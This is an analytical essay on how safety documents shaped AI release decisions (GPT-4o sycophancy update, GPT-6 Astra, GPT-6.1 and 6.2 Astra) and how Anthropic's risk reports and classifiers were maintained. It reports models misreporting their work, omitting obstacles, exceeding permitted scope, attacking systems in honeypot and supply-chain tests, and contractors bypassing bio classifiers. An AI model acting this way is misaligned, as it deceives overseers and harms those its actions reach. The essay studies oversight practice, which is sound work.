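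The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but nobody was required to check for it before a launch.

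The A/B test was also badly suited to catching this fault. It relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn those ratings, so the flattery it learned as a result could also help it pass the test.

The best warning came from experienced model designers at OpenAI, who spend time talking to each new model before launch in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The update had good results despite these doubts, and OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who made the decision.

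The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it was worth following up. If one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%. That is too low to justify abandoning the update, but high enough to justify spending a few days finding out what was bothering them. OpenAI describes a choice between launching and withholding the update, and doesn't mention delaying it to investigate.

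OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches and had considered this update "fairly subtle", so there was no system card that could have helped. For the same reason, it hadn't announced the update in advance, and its release notes included too little information about what had changed. One lesson OpenAI drew was that no launch is really small.

OpenAI then promised to change its launch process. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the designers' hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain known limitations when it announced minor updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good. If OpenAI kept that promise, the post-mortem affected later launches more than any document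 affected this one.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

Before the problem with GPT-6 Astra arose, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already set out what the company must do if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

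On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day, along with a pause in any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI paused this work before it was sure that Astra was Critical. Had it waited for proof, the work could have continued for more than three weeks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. They were all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did well and also found and used two flaws that nobody had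 reported. In a separate assessment with experts, it built an attack that took control of the computer when a browser opened a single file. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

The framework then required safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is much harder to check than whether a model can break into a browser. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made five attempts would succeed at least once about 36% of the time with Astra and about 93% of the time with Sol. Despite this big improvement, refusals alone would not be enough. OpenAI also used classifiers, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for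 a small group of testers. Cyber-defenders in the Daybreak programme would get those functions next.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and said that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The system card came out the same day, so customers could consult it, but it can't have persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

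The evidence on whether Astra would stay within its instructions was less consistent than the evidence on what it could do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had built a "honeypot" test, in which a model faces very hard hacking tasks and has a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. AISI got the opposite result before Astra's public release. In its simulations, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports a figure of 6.3% for Sol. Astra sometimes noted in its reasoning that an action was outside its permitted scope and then did it anyway.

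AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have realised that it was in a simulation. But OpenAI's honeypot test also ran without the safeguards that would have stopped an attack, so their absence can't explain why the two results were opposite. More likely, Astra had learned to avoid some kinds of forbidden shortcut but not others. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the honeypot test related to Astra's training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

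The card had a section on AISI's alignment tests from the start, so OpenAI had at least some of the institute's findings when it released the model. Transformer, an AI news site, wrote that the card painted "a worrying picture" of a model that researchers couldn't confidently control. OpenAI relied partly on monitoring to address this problem. Astra also had to pass what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff could widely use it as a programming agent. The overview doesn't give the result that would have blocked that use.

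The framework probably did change what happened to Astra. OpenAI cited the framework's threshold when it paused the work, and it restricted the cyber functions because of the rating. But the Hugging Face incident, which had already led to a two-week pause in some frontier training, was a second reason for caution, so it's unclear how much OpenAI would have done about Astra without it. OpenAI was also preparing to replace the framework while applying it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The old version needed replacing, but OpenAI wasn't tightly bound by rules it could rewrite during a decision.

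### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September, 25 days after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

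Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. In the passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. A different model had contacted an outside chatbot during training a week earlier.

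Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose an agent updating a customer database finds that it needs a password. A lazy agent would give up, but a persistent one might look for the password in an employee's private files. Training that rewards the agent only for completing the update will tend to produce persistent agents.

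*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a similar problem that OpenAI had already seen in a model trained for very long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, because its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. Those tests may have helped to catch the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI hasn't said so.

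The trade-off explains the problem with scope better than the problem with honesty, because an agent that took the password could still tell the user that it had done so. Training may connect the two problems, since an agent that hides a shortcut can look more successful to whoever scores its work. But that is a fault in the scoring, and users don't have to accept less honest reports in return for a more persistent model.

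OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. Few companies would want to pay for an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were also an excellent product.

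Very little about the internal documents is public. OpenAI hasn't published the model's scores, the limit it failed to meet, or when the company set that limit. It isn't known whether the Safety Advisory Group wrote a recommendation or who made the final decision. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum on a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but most of what outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Jain's remarks to reporters. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so when they withhold one, the public usually doesn't get the document that would have explained the model's faults.

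The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, so staff had results to compare with. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Neither proves that a document changed the outcome. The test results seem to have changed it, though the people who decided may or may not have seen them in a written report.

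OpenAI's next release makes its standard harder to work out. On 17 November, 50 days after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". In a passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI says its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The company was still investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

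OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a decline in honesty about its work, but released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a similar decline. The second decline may have been much smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra also seems to have avoided the earlier model's other fault, since its results on agent tasks were close to those of GPT-6 Astra. But without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the old standard or the company lowered it.

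### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | Stopping criterion set beforehand | Place for qualitative warnings | Likely cost of delay | What the documents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google had danger thresholds, but no results were public at release | Not known | A few weeks at the top of a public ranking | Card followed the release by 22 days |
| GPT-4o update | For misuse, but not for sycophancy | Testers could comment, but good numbers outweighed them | Small, since the older version still worked | Model Spec had no effect; post-mortem led to promised changes |
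| GPT-6 Astra | Yes for capability; only a general standard for safeguards | Expert assessments counted towards the rating | Lost training time; a later start for defenders | Framework led to pauses and restrictions; card came on release day |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No published limit | Promised in 2025; use here not known | A missed October launch | Not known; test results appear to have decided it |

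GPT-6 Astra is the only case with a published threshold that outsiders can connect to a pause. OpenAI could use the threshold to decide when to be more careful, but it was much less useful for deciding when OpenAI had done enough. OpenAI released the model four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical, and people who think this was too soon have no agreed figure to cite. A limit on AISI's supply-chain result, set before the test, would have given both sides a specific figure to debate.

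Expert judgement had more influence over GPT-6 Astra than over the GPT-4o update, but the comparison makes the newer process look better than the evidence justifies. The experts who examined Astra agreed with the test scores, so OpenAI didn't have to choose between them. With GPT-4o, the testers' impressions and the numbers disagreed, and OpenAI followed the numbers. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been a better test of the 2025 promise, but its faults showed up in OpenAI's alignment tests, so the company may never have had to act on an impression alone.

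Delay would have done the least harm with the GPT-4o update. ChatGPT's users already had a working model, and a week's wait would have denied them only an update that OpenAI thought they would barely notice. A delay would have hurt Google more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,437 points on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The best OpenAI model had 1,406, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. A 31-point lead means users would prefer Gemini's answer about 54% of the time. Such a small lead can disappear within weeks, so Google had a reason to hurry, though it could also have finished the model card earlier.

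The restrictions and extra checks on GPT-6 Astra also slowed some legitimate security work, because a model that can find unknown flaws can help defenders repair them before attackers use them. OpenAI accepted this slowdown and the lost training time, which makes Astra the best evidence among the four that a written rule can delay a valuable model.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra risked losing ground to Anthropic, which had just released Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and releasing its successor, an agent known to exceed its authority, would have carried an unusual risk of embarrassment that week. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI had just paused its most advanced training, Florida was asking a court to restrain the company, and its models had entered Australian government websites without permission. OpenAI might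 have made a different decision from the same test results in a quieter month.

These four cases are too few to support any general claim about how often documents change release decisions. A document clearly affected the outcome in one of them. Even if the four were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 81%. But the sample is far from random, since three of the cases come from the same company and all four attracted publicity.

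Publicly known cases can make documents seem more or less influential than they are. Suppose a company makes 100 release decisions and documents change 10 of them. If five of those 10 become public, along with five of the other 90, documents will seem to change half of all decisions. If the company instead keeps quiet about every model that a reviewer stopped, documents will seem to change none. Most of the details also come from the companies. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers is fairly credible because it was embarrassing, but its statements about how well its new safeguards work deserve more checking. An assessor who could read the file on every release decision in a single year, including the uneventful ones, would learn far more than these four cases can show.

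## How the documents are updated and used after release

A safety document describes a model at one moment, but people may rely on it for a year or more. Heron's developer finished its safety case in June and made it valid for twelve months. By December the case could be wrong, even if every statement in it was true when the author signed it.

### What can make a document false

After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained the classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests because it was also blocking too many harmless ones. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. Any blocking rate that testers measured at launch, however, applies to the old classifier, which customers no longer use.

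A document can also become false when users get more out of a model than its testers did. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It is also hard to list in advance everything users might try. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the other systems connected to it. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

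A document can become false even if nobody changes the model. Forged company papers might become cheap enough to defeat Heron's identity checks, or the classifier might stop running after a software update. An incident can also reveal that a claim was never true. The developer then also has to find out what happened while people were relying on it.

### Keeping a safety case current

One method is to attach an indicator to each claim. An indicator is a measurement that should change early if the claim stops being true. The developer sets a limit for it and decides who must act when it crosses the limit. Heron's indicators might be:

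| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier lets through about 1% of malicious requests | 500 secret test requests sent through the live product each week | More than 10 get through | Engineers investigate; the claim is in doubt until they finish |
| An attacker cannot open more than two accounts | Hired investigators try every three months | They open a third | Pause new accounts |
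| A few useful answers are not enough for a major attack | Reports from security firms | One serious attack traced to Heron | Restrict cyber requests |
| Heron cannot carry out a major attack by itself | Repeat the network test with each important new agent tool | One successful takeover | Write a new safety case |

If the classifier still lets through 1% of malicious requests, about five of the 500 will get through in a typical week. The number will exceed the limit of ten by chance about once every 75 weeks, so false alarms will be rare. If the true rate rises to 3%, each weekly test has about an 88% chance of exceeding the limit. The developer would probably learn about the problem within days, whereas an annual review could miss it for months.

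Scheduled reviews are still useful for problems that nobody chose an indicator for. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report's coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication, as it was for the August report, which had the full 30-day gap. Readers could therefore be relying on evidence that is seven months old just before the next report comes out.

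Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, to fill some of this gap. For a model that only staff use, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy requires Anthropic to keep its safeguards as the last report described them or to record important departures, which is useful because a safeguard can weaken through many small changes.

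Deadlines can make the evidence worse if they rush testers. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round of evaluations three days late. The extra days had let the team improve its elicitation, and the company extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. That was reasonable in 2024, but a six-month interval now covers several model releases.

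Developers also need to keep a record of changes to the rules. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In May the company changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's models may significantly help people who want to make such weapons but don't meet the new threshold.

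Anthropic said that the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about. That may be true, but "threshold not reached" could mean different things in reports written before and after the change. A version log at least lets readers see when the wording changed. thezvi accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules but thinks they should need much stronger reasons, particularly when a model is close to a threshold.

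### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an example of a claim that was false from the start. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone make biological weapons. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts. About 50,000 people had access to the models on these platforms, and they had about 133 million exchanges with them.

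Anthropic published its February Risk Report while this gap was open, and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic had wrongly assumed that the classifiers covered everyone who could use the models, though the tests of the classifiers may all have been accurate. Many of the firms that hired the contractors did not screen them well, and Anthropic thinks that even someone seeking help with a known weapon could probably have got a job there.

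Anthropic discovered the problem after the February report, according to Clubic, a French technology site. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed during those eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-team exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-team conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses.

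This is fairly reassuring, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But the check is weakest for the red-team conversations. If about 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, there would still have been about a 5% chance that a random sample of 30 included none of them. Misuse would also have been easy to hide in red-teaming, where questions about biological weapons are expected. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a red-teaming role as the way a malicious person could have got in. Reading the other 348 conversations would probably take a few people a week or two.

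Counting alerts separately for each platform might have revealed the gap much earlier. Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags average between three and four a day. The original classifiers would have flagged a different number, but if they had been working, a whole month without an alert from these platforms would have been very surprising. A company-wide total would have hidden the absence. Sending a known dangerous request through every platform each morning would have been better still, because a missing alert could only have meant that the monitoring had failed.

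Anthropic corrected the February rating from "very low" to "low" and concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". There had been another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key (a password that lets a program use a model) and used it on models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned about this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

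### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. In February, the company was confident that its models were unlikely to do serious harm and that it would notice if they tried. But its models then attacked real organisations during tests, and the company learned of this roughly three months later, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

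People who have seen the evidence disagree about why the rating should have changed. According to Clubic, Claude attributed the increase to incidents with other developers' systems when it reviewed the report. Anthropic thought this was slightly overstated, because some of its uncertainty came from its own incidents. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides, and thinks the company was responding to uncertainty, not to new evidence. But a three-month delay in noticing an attack is evidence about how well a company can detect one, and much of the argument for the low rating depends on detection.

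Anthropic changed its practices as well as its rating. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it extended its monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent use and is building controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker protections. But in a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it found were the only ones.

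A rating can also stay the same while the argument for it gets weaker. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" in August, though rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction" behind it. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

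METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had already found a mistake in the February version of the same section. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what its models could do, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". If 19 of 20 people say a model couldn't replace a junior researcher and one doesn't reply, reporting "0 of 20" instead of "0 of 19" hardly changes the statistics, but the person who didn't reply might have been the only one to say yes. METR also recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. It later published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

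### What the law requires

Anthropic made these corrections under its own policy, which it can rewrite. Developers also have some legal duties to report. In the European Union, companies can use the general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report for each of their riskiest models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) requires a transparency report for each new frontier model.

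| Document | When it is due | Main reader | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | By release, with later updates | The European Commission's AI Office | Very little from the regulator's copy; sensitive details from any public summary |
| California transparency report | By release of a new or substantially changed model | The public | Trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety, with an explanation |

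The Californian rule makes it much harder for a company to publish a model's first safety document weeks after its release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The European rule gives a regulator information that the public may never see, so the regulator can check more of the safety argument, but customers have to trust it to do so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has chosen to require audits. A reporting deadline doesn't help when nobody has noticed an incident, because it is counted from when the developer learns about it. An auditor could have asked Anthropic to show that its classifiers were running on every platform, and might have found the gap months earlier.

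Under its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, OpenAI uses one set of risk assessments for both the California and EU laws. The document it calls a Model Report in the EU is also its transparency report in California, and it publishes further details in its system cards. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU. The framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

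OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework alongside the new one, partly so that it can go beyond what the law requires, so staff have to keep two sets of definitions consistent. The new framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, when the danger is that they will get around human oversight. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach might therefore have been covered, but its developers could also have decided that it wasn't.

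OpenAI promises to revise its European Model Reports after risky changes to a model and after serious incidents. Every six months, it also decides whether the reports for its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

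The exception for a planned release saves work but could leave customers with an outdated report. Many businesses keep using an older model after a new one comes out, and the report on the new model may contain little about the one they use. A launch can also be delayed, as GPT-6.1 Astra's was. If OpenAI had skipped an update in September because it expected to launch that model in October, its reason for skipping the update would have disappeared within weeks. A sensible rule would be to reconsider the update whenever the planned launch doesn't happen.

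Changes to the framework have stricter deadlines. OpenAI assesses the framework at least once every twelve months and publishes important changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The Safety and Security Committee and the board of the Irish company also receive these changes. Outsiders can therefore follow changes to the framework more easily than changes to the evidence about any one model.

### What customers need and don't get

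A business that builds a product on someone else's model has to make its own safety argument, which requires evidence from the developer. Barrett and colleagues explored this problem using a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, partly because Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming was already available.

RobotCorp could not simply reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, because its top-level claim was about Gemini working inside Google, under Google's oversight. RobotCorp would give an agent different tools and have different people check its code, and a mistake could end up in a machine that injures someone. Google DeepMind's test results might still be useful if RobotCorp used the same version of the model. But the argument that people would catch all but the most skilled sabotage depends on who those people are and how much code they have to read.

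RobotCorp needs a component safety case, an argument about the model alone that customers can include in their own safety cases. It would work much like an engine manufacturer's evidence in the safety case for an aircraft. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers don't currently supply these. A system card contains some of the same test results, but it doesn't specify which ones RobotCorp can rely on when its own engineers supply the oversight.

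Suppose RobotCorp's agent makes 50,000 code changes a year and puts a hidden, dangerous flaw in one of every 10,000, or five a year. If RobotCorp's reviewers catch 90% of them, about one flaw reaches the robots every two years. Then the developer updates the model, and its flaws become harder to spot, so the reviewers catch only half. Now two or three flaws a year reach the robots. But the reviewers also catch only two or three a year, down from four or five, so judging by RobotCorp's records, the agent seems to have improved.

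RobotCorp would need the developer to test how well the model can hide flaws and to repeat the test after each update. It would also need a version number that changes whenever the model or its safeguards do, enough notice to test each new version, and a written list of the conditions under which the developer's claims hold. One condition might be that two people review any code that controls a robot's arm. If RobotCorp later drops to one reviewer, it will know it can no longer rely on the claim.

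Customers should also report what they learn to the developer. RobotCorp might be the first to discover that the agent disables a safety check whenever a test takes too long, and other customers would want to know. OpenAI's framework lists user feedback as one way to discover incidents, but a customer can't easily tell whether a fault matters unless it knows which claims the developer makes.

Developers have reasons not to supply component cases. They don't know what every customer will build, and a customer whose robot hurts someone could use a broad promise against them in court. A narrow case could avoid much of this problem. Heron's developer could promise only that a named version let through about 1% of a described set of malicious requests, and that it would tell customers within a week if a later test gave a worse result. Customers would still have to show that this was good enough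 for their own products.

### Candour and publication

A safety case is most useful inside a company when employees can state problems bluntly, such as that a monitor misses half the attacks or that a supplier doesn't check its staff. If published, these statements could help an attacker, inform a competitor or support a lawsuit. Employees who expect everything they write to be published may leave these statements out, and then the people approving the model won't see them.

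Companies usually write a full report and publish a redacted version. Anthropic's policy lets it remove material to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. Anthropic promises to mark each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees get the unredacted report, so the people who work on the models can compare the two versions.

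Public safety is a good reason to withhold a method of attack, but outsiders have more trouble judging redactions that protect trade secrets. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed commercially sensitive text when it thought the public benefit didn't justify revealing it, which meant weighing its own interests against everyone else's. Anthropic (2025) had handled this problem quite well in an earlier pilot report, showing all the redacted text to METR and an internal team and asking both whether the redactions were appropriate. For the February 2026 section on automated research, METR saw five passages that the public could not.

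Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says none of its models has crossed it, so the policy doesn't yet require a review, however much Anthropic redacts. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one but had not done so when the August report came out.

In its review of the August report, Claude objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Claude thought the company could have published a summary without the sensitive details. It also found one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic considered these criticisms fair and added some qualifications, but it kept the incident redacted.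 Readers know that something important is missing but can't tell whether it would change their view of the rating.

Outsiders have found mistakes when companies let them look. METR noticed the miscounted survey answer. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", which was hard to reconcile with its own "low" rating for engineered misalignment. He had doubted that the Risk Reports would be worth much but changed his mind after reading how much Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed. Other developers can also learn from these disclosures, and Anthropic said it described its failures partly so that they would check for the same gaps. However, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

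Rivals that disclose no gaps may still have them. A company that looks hard for mistakes and publishes them will seem less safe than one that never looks. Anthropic's disclosures brought critical headlines, and its incidents brought two letters from members of Congress. If voluntary disclosure keeps drawing this response, executives may decide to publish less. Laws that require the same disclosures from every large developer would reduce the disadvantage for companies that report their mistakes.

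Companies have a strong security reason to delay publishing details of a flaw while it is open, but a much weaker one after they fix it. Anthropic closed the classifier gap in April and described it in August, and nobody has shown that the description helped an attacker. Liability is a harder problem because a lawsuit can come years after the fix. Even so, a company that writes nothing down may look worse in court than one that found a problem and corrected it.

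When details must stay secret, the best available compromise is an outside reviewer who sees everything and can publish a judgement without revealing them. Anthropic's policy already describes such a reviewer, who would have no financial interest in the company and could publish criticism that contained no confidential information. If the policy's rules applied to every heavily redacted report, whatever the model's capabilities, readers could learn whether a hidden incident undermines the rating without learning what happened.
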